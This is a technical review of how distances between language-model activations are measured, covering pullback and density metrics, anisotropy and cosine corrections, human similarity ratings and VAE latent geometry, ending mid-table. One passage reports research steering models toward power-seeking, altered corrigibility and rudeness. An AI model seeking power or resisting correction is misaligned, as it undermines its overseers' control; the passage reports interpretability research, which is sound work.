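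The density-based metric differs from Euclidean distance over long paths, because it lengthens them where natural activations are rare. If the density is 1 on the weekly circle and 0 everywhere else, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, a step off the circle counts as ten times its Euclidean length, while a step along it keeps almost exactly its Euclidean length. Between opposite points, the straight path through the centre has length 20 and the path around the circle has length 3.1, so the shortest path follows the circle.

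Their pullback metric is

$$G_F(h)=J^\top g_y J+\varepsilon I,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the probabilities of the answers, $g_y$ measures distance between those probabilities, and the small term $\varepsilon I$ gives a short length to steps that have no effect. If a small step leaves the curve in a direction that the later layers ignore, it is expensive under the density metric and almost free under the pullback metric.

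Both views can be right about the same model. A one-dimensional curve runs in only one direction at each point, so the huge differences in stretching between directions don't affect distances along it. Those distances keep their proportions if the later layers stretch the curve by the same factor along its whole length. The correlation of 0.99 for weekdays suggests that the stretching is nearly uniform, while the 0.89 for months suggests that it varies more. Neither correlation tests whether Euclidean distance would correctly compare a small step along the curve with one that leaves it.

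Using output distances alone is also a problem, because they can compress long distances even more than the straight lines across the circle do. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the correct weekday and 10% to each of its neighbours. The Hellinger distances between its outputs for days one, two and three apart are then 0.66, 0.95 and 1.00. If the model instead assigns 100% to the correct day, all pairs of different days are equally far apart.

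The shortest path through all possible outputs also need not follow the order of the concept. With fully confident predictions, moving probability directly from Monday to Thursday gives a path of length 1.11, while going through Tuesday and Wednesday takes three steps of that length, for a total of 3.33. A pure pullback metric would therefore favour skipping the days in between.

Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by first choosing a path along the natural outputs, then searching for activations that reproduce it. In the car simulation, they also tried the shortest path through all possible outputs, and the activations that reproduced it left the natural curve. The agreement between the density and pullback paths therefore depends on restricting the outputs to natural ones.

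### Learning the metric

Oozeer and colleagues tested a pullback metric without fitting a curve through ordered averages. They trained a small network to map each activation to a short vector, so that Euclidean distances between these vectors matched the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The pullback metric of this small network takes much less computation than that of Llama's remaining layers.

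On weekdays, they also computed the exact pullback metric through the last three layers. On average, the shortest paths under the two metrics differed by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, so the small network is a good substitute on that task. They didn't test the match for months, letters or ages.

The learned metric's paths had about one-twelfth as much energy as the better of a straight line and a fitted curve on weekdays, and less than half as much on months. But they had 1.5 times as much on letters and 2.8 times as much on ages. They passed through only 14% of the ages between the start and the target, while the fitted curve passed through 95%. We would expect this if shortest paths in output space skip intermediate values, but an undertrained network could also explain the higher energy.

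In the same experiments, the fitted curve barely improved on a straight line for weekdays, with energies of 0.1011 and 0.1014. But both paths ended with only about 5% probability on the target weekday, so neither really reached its target, and the result isn't clearly a failure to reproduce the earlier one. The learned metric's path ended at 20%, but it replaced the whole activation while the other two changed only 64 components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

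### When a straight line is enough

Some concepts lie on a nearly straight curve. Gupta and Shenk studied how seven models represent the time horizon of a task, from one day to 500 years. They projected average activations for ten horizons onto a probe direction. In every model, the logarithm of the horizon accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these projections, averaged over layers. The ten horizons are very unlikely to be evenly spaced in days, so, as with durations, it is hard to tell whether the models represent them on a logarithmic scale or only in order.

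They also divided the length of the curve through the averages by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio was above 1.5 in early layers, about the same as for a semicircle, and fell to nearly 1 in the middle layers.

Steering gave a similar result. At most depths, the energies of straight and curved paths were indistinguishable. In nine of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the difference never exceeded 0.0005. The main exception was Gemma2-2B on prompts that only implied the time horizon, where the curved path was much better at some depths. For most of these models, steering along this concept in a straight line works nearly as well as following the curve, although distances would still not match differences in days because the scale is logarithmic.

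### Concepts without a known distance

Traits such as seeking power have no known structure, like that of the calendar or alphabet, to check distances against. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to detect curvature directly for such traits. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes and reconstruct the activations from them. Then they divided the length of the shortest path between two codes, measured with the decoder's pullback metric, by the straight-line distance between them. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence that activation space isn't Euclidean.

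But this ratio divides a distance between activations by a distance between codes, and the two are in different units. A decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 without any curvature. A linear decoder that stretched some directions more than others would give different ratios for different pairs. The ratios therefore don't establish that the space is curved.

Their steering method adds products of an activation's entries as extra coordinates, moves in a straight line in this larger space, and maps the result back to an activation, so the path in the original space can curve. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary linear steering. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, it did slightly worse than linear steering in the same model (17 points against 21) but much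 better in Phi-3.5-mini (93 against 2).

Results were mixed when the models wrote freely. In Llama, linear steering raised a judge model's rating of rudeness by 86 points out of 100, and curved steering raised it by 26. In Phi, curved steering raised it by 100 and linear steering by 61. Following a curved path can therefore sometimes change behaviour more effectively, but these experiments can't show whether distances along the path are correct, because nobody has an independent measure of how far apart two degrees of power-seeking should be.

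## Do distances agree with human judgements of similarity?

Cosine similarity between ordinary language-model activations agrees only loosely with human judgements of similarity. A major reason is that a few directions account for so much of the activations' size or variation that the rest have little effect on the result. Removing those directions improves the agreement, but models trained specifically to compare texts still agree better with human judgements. People's ratings fit better with selected directions, such as the one from "soft" to "hard", sometimes strongly.

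### How a few directions dominate cosine

Activations are anisotropic when they crowd into a few directions instead of spreading evenly through the space. One cause is a shared mean direction. Take two vectors of length 1 at right angles, so that their cosine is 0, and add to both the same vector of length 3, which is at right angles to each of them. Their dot product rises from 0 to 9 and their squared lengths rise from 1 to 10, so their cosine is now 9/10, or 0.9. More generally, if the original vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, and the shared vector has length $s$, the new cosine is

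$$\frac{c+s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s=3$, even two vectors that were opposite now have a cosine of 0.8, so all cosines lie between 0.8 and 1. Their order hasn't changed, so their rank correlation with human ratings hasn't either. Cosine can therefore be high between unrelated texts and still rank pairs well, but we can't interpret a cosine of 0.9 until we know what is normal for that model.

Adding a shared vector can change the order of cosine similarities if the original vectors differ in length. For example, $(0.2,0)$ and $(-0.2,0)$ have a cosine of -1, while $(2,0)$ and $(1.6,1.2)$ have a cosine of 0.8. Adding a third coordinate of 3 to all four raises the first cosine to 0.99 and the second to 0.94. The first pair ends up with the higher cosine because its vectors are much shorter than the shared one. Euclidean distance doesn't change, because the shared vector cancels when we subtract one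 vector from the other.

A large coordinate that varies from one activation to the next is a bigger problem, and it affects both cosine and Euclidean distance. Cosine adds up products of entries and Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so a coordinate with values 100 times as large as the others can count 10,000 times as much. If that coordinate has little to do with meaning, the distances will have little to do with it either.

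### From BERT to current models

Parupudi (2026) reviews earlier work on this problem in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so even two random sentences look similar by cosine. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity and hide how much information the other dimensions contain. Kovaleva and colleagues found in the same year that removing such dimensions from BERT harms the model, so a dimension can distort cosine similarity and still matter for the model's computation. Also in 2021, Cai and colleagues complicated the single-cone picture by showing that the vectors form separate clusters and are spread more evenly within a cluster than they appear to be overall.

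Later models can have far larger outliers. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described "massive activations" in large language models, which are single entries in the thousands. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 entries. If two activations share one entry of 8,000 and their other entries are unrelated numbers about 10 in size, their cosine is 0.998.

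But the same study found maximum values of only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, which need hundreds of principal components to account for most of the variance. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

The difference between models also appears in comparisons of concept directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares negation directions, each extracted from sentences in one language. In two Gemma-3 models, a single very large dimension inflated the cosines between languages, so the researchers set it to zero before comparing. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest dimension changed the cosines by at most 0.002. A negation direction is the difference between the average activations for negated and ordinary sentences, so the large dimension in Gemma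 must differ between the two averages, or it would have cancelled out. After the correction, the cosines between languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 across all the models, so the large dimension did not account for all of the similarity between languages.

Anisotropy also depends on where in the model the activations are read. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example from Mamba, a non-transformer language model that keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The figure was 0.453 when the researchers instead averaged the token outputs for each sentence and compared those averages.

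### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers have several ways to correct for anisotropy before computing cosines. Centring subtracts the average activation of a reference dataset. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. Whitening extends this to every direction, including those that combine several coordinates. With $\mu$ for the average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, it replaces each activation $x$ with

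$$\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

A fourth method, which Mu and Viswanath introduced for word vectors in 2018, removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most and leaves the others unchanged.

Here is how these methods treat three activations, $a=(60,1,0)$, $b=(40,1,0)$ and $c=(60,0,1)$. Suppose the first coordinate has nothing to do with meaning, and has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 over the whole dataset. The other two each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then $a$ and $b$ have the same meaning, and $c$ has a different one.

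| Treatment | Cosine of $a$ and $b$ (same meaning) | Cosine of $a$ and $c$ (different meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centring | −0.98 | 0.99 |
| Standardising | 0 | 0.5 |
| Removing the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |

Centring stops all the cosines from being close to 1, but the first coordinate still dominates, and now the wrong pair looks similar. Standardising gives that coordinate no more influence than any other. Even that is too much influence when there are only three coordinates, but it would hardly matter with thousands. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening gives the same result as standardising.

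Each method makes an assumption about which parts of an activation carry meaning. Centring assumes that whatever the examples in the reference dataset have in common is irrelevant to the comparison. If the dataset contains only animals, centring removes most of what makes an animal different from a car. It also changes what a cosine of zero means. If we centre $n$ vectors on their own average and they end up with equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.006 for 171 emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues centre their emotion vectors in this way, so a negative cosine between two emotions may mean only that they are less alike than most pairs, not that they are opposites.

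Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so cosines between standardised activations depend on the choice of axes. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If these directions are the coordinate axes, standardising gives them equal variance. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardising divides them by the same number and one direction still dominates. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the choice of axes is arbitrary because such a rotation doesn't change what the model computes. Cosines computed after centring, whitening or removing the top directions don't depend on the axes.

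Whitening gives directions with little variation as much weight as those with a lot, so it amplifies noise if the small variations are mostly noise. It also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 entries, that takes at least several thousand examples and preferably many more.

All these corrections apply to activations. Probes transform in the opposite way, so the equivalent of whitening for probes gives high-variance directions more weight, as the weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues does.

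### How much the corrections help

Parupudi tested 19 encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector. Ten were trained to compare texts, and nine were plain language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For these nine, Parupudi averaged the token vectors or used the last one. Each encoder scored pairs of texts from seven datasets. Three datasets have graded similarity scores as labels, and the other four have yes-or-no labels, such as whether two questions are duplicates or whether one sentence follows from another.

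Nine encoders were "crowded", meaning that a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. GPT-2 was the worst, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. On the crowded encoders, the rank correlation between cosine and the labels averaged 0.324 over all seven datasets. It averaged 0.496 on graded similarity and was 0.121 on inference.

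Removing the direction with the most variance raised the overall average correlation with human judgements from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing the top ten raised it to 0.417. Cosine's correlation improved on all nine crowded encoders. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect, so the benefit didn't come from having fewer dimensions. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information.

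These results apply only to removing the top directions. Whitening rescales every direction, so it could help more or do more harm. Parupudi notes that Timkey and van Schijndel used standardising to correct cosine similarity, but Parupudi's comparison includes neither standardising nor whitening.

We can also change the measure instead of the vectors. On the crowded encoders, comparing only the rank order of two vectors' entries improved the correlation by 0.053 over cosine. An entry of 8,000 then counts only as the largest entry, whether the next largest is 7,000 or 7. Measures that add up absolute differences rather than squared ones also beat cosine, though most by less. On the well-spread encoders, no measure had a useful advantage.

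Euclidean distance did 0.006 worse than cosine on the crowded encoders, even though a shared mean has no effect on it. This suggests that the shared mean harms rankings less than the few directions with very high variance do. Parupudi's other measurements also support this. The amount by which the best alternative beat cosine had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine between random pairs. But GPT-2 is an outlier that strengthens the first correlation, and the gap is smaller for rank correlations.

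### Moving unrelated entities back towards 90 degrees

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for anisotropy with a method close to whitening. The researchers took 128 random entities from Wikidata, a database of people, places and things, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name in GPT2-Large, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The angles between these activations were systematically shifted away from 90 degrees at every layer, which the researchers attribute to a dominant direction that all the activations share. Measuring more entities hardly changed the centre of the distribution of angles.

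They then replaced the ordinary dot product $u^\top v$ with $u^\top M^{-1}v$, where

$$M=\mathrm{average}\big(kk^\top\big)$$

over 100,000 activations $k$ from Wikipedia text at the same layer. Unlike whitening, this doesn't subtract the average activation first. Instead, the shared direction makes $M$ large along itself, so the inverse shrinks it. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues has a similar form but uses the unembedding vectors instead of the activations.

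Suppose the unit vectors in the earlier example, which have a shared vector of length 3 added, are spread evenly over 99 other dimensions. Their mean square is 1/99 in each of these dimensions and 9 along the shared direction, so $M^{-1}$ multiplies components in the 99 dimensions by 99 and the shared component by 1/9. For two perpendicular unit vectors with the shared vector added, the corrected dot product is $9/9=1$ and each corrected squared length is $99+1=100$. The correction therefore lowers their cosine from 0.9 to 0.01, an angle of 89.4 degrees.

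In all three models, the corrected angles were centred close to 90 degrees, but this is almost guaranteed whatever the models have learned. If the entities' activations are distributed like those used to compute $M$, the corrected squared length of an activation averages exactly $d$, the number of dimensions, while the corrected dot product of two independent activations averages less than 1. The typical cosine is therefore close to zero, so the typical angle is close to 90 degrees. Golechha and colleagues made a similar objection to the causal inner product.

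Hu, Cao and colleagues report that the pairs with the highest corrected cosines were still mostly related in meaning, so the correction removed the shared direction without erasing these relationships. They did not compare the cosines with human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would rank the pairs in the same order.

### Human ratings of words

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared activations with survey ratings from 1,750 people. The respondents rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. The analysis used 32 of these scales.

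The researchers put each word into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts to get the word's vector. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B because the structure was clear at these layers in preliminary tests. For each scale, they built an axis from ten pairs of opposites. For the scale from bad to good, they subtracted the vector for "bad" from the vector for "good", did the same for "great" and "terrible" and eight other pairs, and averaged the differences.

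A word's position on an axis is the dot product of its vector with the axis direction. These positions correlated with the average human ratings at above 0.3 on every scale and above 0.8 on the best ones. The correlation was slightly higher in the smaller model. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

This design avoids the problem of a shared mean. If the same vector $m$ is added to every word's vector $w$, the word's projection on an axis $f$ changes from $w\cdot f$ to $w\cdot f+m\cdot f$. The added term is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the correlation with human ratings. The shared vector also cancels when the researchers subtract one opposite from the other to build the axes. It would raise the cosines between word vectors, however, and the prompts raise them further because much of each prompt is the same for every word.

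Kozlowski and Boutyline also compared the axes with each other and found that the cosine between two axes closely followed the correlation between the corresponding scales in the survey. For example, if people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as soft, the axes for those two scales would tend to point in similar directions. The first three principal components of the 32 axes accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with the roughly 9% expected if all the axes were perpendicular.

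These cosines also predicted how steering a word along one axis changed the model's answers about another. The researchers added an axis direction, scaled to 33% of the activation's length, to the activations of a word in the prompt. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect was larger for pairs of axes with a higher cosine. It was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was steering's effect on the intended scale.

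The study is good evidence that models store information about meaning in a form that resembles human associations, but weaker evidence that distances between whole activations match human judgements. The researchers chose the axes using their knowledge of the scales, and 32 axes cover only a small part of a vector with 3,072 entries. Two words could have the same position on every axis and still be far apart because they differ in other ways, such as frequency or grammatical form.

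### Words in different contexts

The distance between two words' activations also depends on the prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that emphasised, for example, a word's category or its sensory properties. They measured how each word's activation moved when the prompt changed. If every word moved by the same vector, Euclidean distances between words would be the same in every prompt.

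The words did not all move in the same way. In the four models with detailed results, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance in these movements, and a word's movement typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction. The models therefore have no single distance between two words such as "hope" and "carpet", even at one layer.

Part of this variation follows human ratings of concreteness. Words that people rate as more concrete moved in directions closer to the average, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 depending on the model and depth. These correlations are consistent but modest, corresponding to at most about 17% of the variation in ranks. Concreteness is a property of single words, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the distance between two words matches how similar people find them.

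Hu, Niu and Varma mainly compared language models with each other, using centred kernel alignment. This measure compares two models' tables of similarities between the same words after removing the shared average, and it equals 1 when the resulting tables differ only in scale. At corresponding depths, it stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, apart from a modest drop near the final layers. The models' word similarities in a given prompt therefore match each other fairly well. They could still differ from human judgements, because models trained on similar text could depart from those judgements in the same ways.

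### Sentence vectors from models not trained for comparison

Comparing sentences requires one vector per sentence, and how we build that vector can matter more than the sentence itself. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, built three vectors for the same sentence in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. These are older transformers that read a whole text at once rather than predicting the next word. The three vectors were the average of the sentence's token vectors, the vector of a special token called CLS that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of a random token.

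They measured the cosines between these vectors on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. They then trained linear classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. If cosine measures how much information two kinds of vector share, classifiers trained on kinds with a high cosine between them should do about equally well on the tasks.

The distance between two vectors often did not reflect how differently they performed. In Electra and DeBERTa, the CLS vector was almost perpendicular to the average vector, yet the two performed similarly. In RoBERTa, they were close together but performed very differently. On a test of agreement between determiners and nouns, for example, the average and CLS vectors scored 0.97 and 0.92 in Electra but 0.66 and 0.34 in RoBERTa.

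Nastase and Merlo also tested whether the perpendicular vectors store information in different ways. They trained a small network to recognise the pattern of phrases in a sentence from one kind of vector, then gave it another kind. The network still performed well for BERT and Electra, so the CLS and average vectors encode the pattern in much the same form, even though they are almost perpendicular in Electra.

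Anisotropy could explain both halves of this result, because a large constant component can give vectors with the same information a low cosine and vectors with different information a high one. Suppose the average vector is $(3,0,x)$ and the CLS vector is $(0,3,x)$, where $x$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Their cosine is only 0.1, but a classifier that uses the third coordinate works equally well on both. The vectors $(10,x)$ and $(10,0)$ have a cosine of 0.995, but only the first shows whether the subject is plural.

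Nastase and Merlo compared different vectors for the same sentence and showed that cosine is a poor guide to how much linguistic information two vectors share. Cosine is usually used to compare different sentences whose vectors were built by the same method, and their results don't show how well it does that. They also didn't test generative models or models tuned for similarity.

### Models trained to make cosine work

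Search engines and similar systems usually use text embeddings from models trained contrastively. During training, such a model receives pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, along with texts that don't match. A common training loss, which You describes, is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(u,v_i)/\tau}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of a matching pair and the sum runs over $v$ and the vectors of the other texts. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, determines how much small differences in cosine matter. The loss is low when the matching text has a clearly higher cosine than the others.

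This training discourages anisotropy because, when the vectors are crowded together, the model has to spread them out to reduce the loss. For example, with one matching text, two others and $\tau=0.05$, if the match has a cosine of 0.8 and the others 0.6, the fraction in the formula is 0.96 and the loss is almost zero. If the cosines are instead 0.998 and 0.996, the fraction is 0.34, barely above the 1/3 expected from a random guess.

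Contrastive training usually spreads a model's vectors out. In Parupudi's study, nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders were well spread. The exception, E5-Mistral, remained crowded, and other measures worked better on it than cosine. One plain language model, multilingual BERT, was also well spread. Across the ten well-spread models, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the labels, compared with 0.324 across the crowded ones. Measuring how crowded a model's vectors are is therefore safer than inferring it from how the model was trained.

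Cosine's success on text embeddings doesn't carry over to ordinary residual-stream activations. The contrastive loss depends on the cosine between finished text vectors, so training directly adjusts the model to make that cosine meaningful. Training a language model only to predict the next token doesn't do this. "The opposite of hot is" and "In winter the lake gets very" can both be followed by "cold", so this training favors similar final activations for them, although few people would call the two texts similar.

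## Where does the comparison with generative models' latent spaces fail?

Researchers first used the pullback metric on image-generating models. In those models, Euclidean distances between latent vectors can differ arbitrarily between training runs, but pullback distances should stay the same. Language models lack several of the conditions that make this work. An activation can change in many directions with barely any effect on the output, there is no agreed way to measure distances between outputs, and a path between two activations passes through vectors that no text produces. Studying one concept in one task restores some of these conditions.

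### Distances in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image. For every pixel, the decoder gives a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which describes how uncertain it is:

$$f(z)=\mu(z)+\sigma(z)\odot\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

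Arvanitidis and colleagues define the distance between two latent vectors as the length of the shortest path between them, measured on the decoded images. The noise makes this length random, so they average the pullback metric over the noise. With one latent number and one pixel, the slope of the output is $\mu'+\sigma'\varepsilon$. Its average square is $\mu'^2+\sigma'^2$, because $\varepsilon$ averages 0 and $\varepsilon^2$ averages 1. The general formula has the same form:

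$$\overline M=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

The first term measures how much the decoded image changes, and the second how much the decoder's uncertainty changes. If uncertainty is low near the training data and high elsewhere, it rises and falls again along any path that leaves the data and returns, and both changes add to the path's length. Suppose $\sigma$ for a single pixel is 0.1 near the data and 10 elsewhere. A path that starts and ends near the data but crosses the uncertain region then has a length of at least $9.9+9.9=19.8$, so the shortest paths tend to stay near the data.

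An ordinary network doesn't learn such a $\sigma$, because it isn't trained on points away from the data. Many public VAE implementations fix $\sigma$ at 1, which makes the second term zero. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead built the inverse of the variance from bell-shaped functions centred on the encoded training data, so that $\sigma$ rises with distance from the data.

They tested the metric on images of handwritten digits by grouping latent vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. When the new metric replaced Euclidean distance, the F-measure, a score for how well the groups match the true digits, rose from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. The decoded image also changed smoothly from a 0 to a 1 along the shortest path under the new metric, but abruptly along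 a straight line in latent space.

Averaging the metric can give a different result from averaging the lengths. If a step has length 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average length is 1, but the square root of its average squared length is 1.41. In *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022) point out that the averaged metric can therefore penalise paths through regions where lengths are very uncertain. They prove that the two approaches converge as the number of data dimensions grows, but for a different family of models from VAEs.

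### When straight latent lines are nearly shortest

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found that the correction hardly changed the paths in VAEs trained on celebrity faces and photographs of house numbers, with 32 latent dimensions. They used the plain metric $J^\top J$, without the uncertainty term. The shortest paths were only a little shorter than those produced by straight latent lines, and the images along the two kinds of path looked alike. The distances between faces also fitted almost perfectly into a flat Euclidean space, which is direct evidence of low curvature. On an artificial saddle-shaped surface, by contrast, the shortest path was about 35% shorter than the one produced by a straight latent line.

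They then checked whether similar images were close together. They sorted faces into four groups by hair colour and whether the mouth was open, and house numbers into ten groups by digit. Their score is one minus the share of the total squared distance that lies within groups. Geodesic distance scored 0.778 on faces, against 0.764 for straight-line latent distance, and 0.9025 against 0.9021 on digits.

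Both distances score highly, and their scores are close. But even a useless distance would score highly, because most pairs of images come from different groups. If all images were equally far apart, the score would be 0.752 for the four groups of 100 faces and 0.902 for the ten groups of 50 digits. Both distances beat these baselines only slightly, geodesic distance by about twice as much as straight-line distance.

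Low curvature doesn't make latent Euclidean distance correct either, because a decoder can stretch some latent directions more than others without creating any curvature.

Leaving out the uncertainty term may explain part of the disagreement. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues argue in *Pulling back information geometry* (2022) that latent distances need the decoder's uncertainty to follow the data. They trained four VAEs on images of the digit 1 and got a sensible geometry only in the two whose decoders they had forced to be uncertain away from the data.

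### Measuring distributions instead of images

The same paper replaces decoded images with probability distributions and measures changes in them with the pullback Fisher metric, which researchers now also use for language models. The metric also works for decoders that assign probabilities to categories, as a softmax does.

In one test, Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues trained a VAE on recordings of a person walking. Moving in a straight line through the latent space produced implausible poses, while following the shortest path consistently produced meaningful ones.

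They say the method works well only if the decoder is uncertain wherever training data are scarce. Next-token training does not train a language model to be uncertain about unnatural activations. In the experiments of Finlayson and colleagues, artificial activations usually had no barrier between them, so a path through them could be short. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore needed a separate metric, based on how common natural activations are, to keep paths near those activations.

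### Distances that survive retraining

A VAE's latent coordinates depend on arbitrary details of training. If we smoothly warp the latent space, build the inverse warp into the decoder and adjust the distribution of latent vectors to match, the model will generate the same images with the same probabilities. Two training runs can therefore place the same pair of images at very different Euclidean distances from each other.

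Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that geodesic distances under the pullback metric don't have this problem. Suppose two decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ produce the same surface of images. The map $A=f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ converts each latent vector of the first model into the matching one of the second, so that

$$f_b(A(z))=f_a(z).$$

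A path in the first latent space and its converted version in the second decode to the same images, so they have the same length. The shortest paths must therefore have the same length. Euclidean latent distances can share this property only if the surface is flat.

The proof assumes that the latent space is bounded and closed and that the decoder is smooth. The decoder must map different latent vectors to different images, and its Jacobian must have full column rank, so that every small latent step changes the image. All the decoders under comparison must produce the same surface.

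To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Geodesic distances varied less between models than Euclidean distances for both digits and celebrity faces, even though the decoder for faces might have mapped different latent vectors to the same image. In an example with faces, the straight and shortest paths looked alike, as Shao and colleagues had found, so two paths can look alike even when one gives a more reliable distance.

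The case against Euclidean distance is weaker in a language model than in a VAE. We can't freely warp a residual stream with RMSNorm, because the weights around it can compensate only for rotations and a common rescaling.

The case for geodesic distance is also weaker, because a model's behavior on texts determines its predictions only at the activations that texts produce. Suppose two models give identical predictions for every possible text. As we move an activation from its value in one text to its value in another, the first model's prediction might change directly from one word to another, while the second model's passes through a long series of unrelated words. The path would then be longer in the second model, even though the two models behave identically on every text.

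### From activations to outputs

An image decoder turns a few numbers into many. The one in the VAE for faces turned 32 latent numbers into 12,288 pixel values. According to Shao and colleagues, a decoder's Jacobian has full rank if the activation function is smooth and either always increasing or always decreasing, and if every weight matrix has the highest possible rank. We can check both conditions without computing the Jacobian.

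In a language model, by contrast, the final normalisation can remove directions from an activation, and the measured metric is close to zero in most of the remaining directions.

A degenerate metric is still usable. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, group inputs at distance zero from each other into equivalence classes, and we can then measure distances between classes. With $G=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, for example, $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ belong to one class, and $(3,0)$ is 2 away from both. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) notes that this grouping preserves most of a metric's useful properties. But if the difference between two inputs doesn't affect the chosen output, the distance between them is zero, even if people would say they differ in meaning.

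Some researchers studying language models avoid the degenerate metric by using a different matrix. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, trained a small encoder to compress each 768-number activation from layer 9 of BERT into 64 numbers. The encoder's pullback metric $J^\top J$ would be a degenerate 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64. They instead used the 64-by-64 matrix $JJ^\top$, adding a small constant before inverting it to keep the inversion stable.

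They admit that calling this a pullback metric is an "abuse of language", because $JJ^\top$ is really a co-metric. Unlike $J^\top J$, its inverse determines the length of the shortest activation step that can produce a given code step. For $J=(2\;\;0)$, the pullback metric is $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$, because the encoder doubles steps in the first direction and deletes steps in the second. The inverse co-metric is ¼, so a code step of length 1 needs an activation step of length at least ½.

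Konior and colleagues computed this matrix for every token, averaged the matrices over each sentence with a method suited to their geometry, and trained a classifier on these averages. They compared it with a classifier trained on the average activation. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Average activation | Matrices from an untrained encoder | Matrices from the trained encoder |
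|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| Common-sense statements (CREAK) | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.632 |

An encoder with random weights gave more than half of the improvement in every task. The matrices evidently contain information that averaging the activations discards, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on the encoder learning the shape of the data. The metric also comes from an added encoder rather than BERT's later layers, so the experiment can't show which activations BERT processes similarly.

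### Which output should we measure?

Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that every latent distance depends on how we measure distance between observations, but reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice much easier. A next-token distribution has no such units, and Cavanagh and colleagues describe three metrics we could pull back from it: one based on the Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities, one on the angle between those lists, and one on Fisher information.

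These metrics can disagree even about a model with only two possible tokens:

| Change in one token's probability | Euclidean length | Angle (radians) | Fisher length |
|---|---|---|---|
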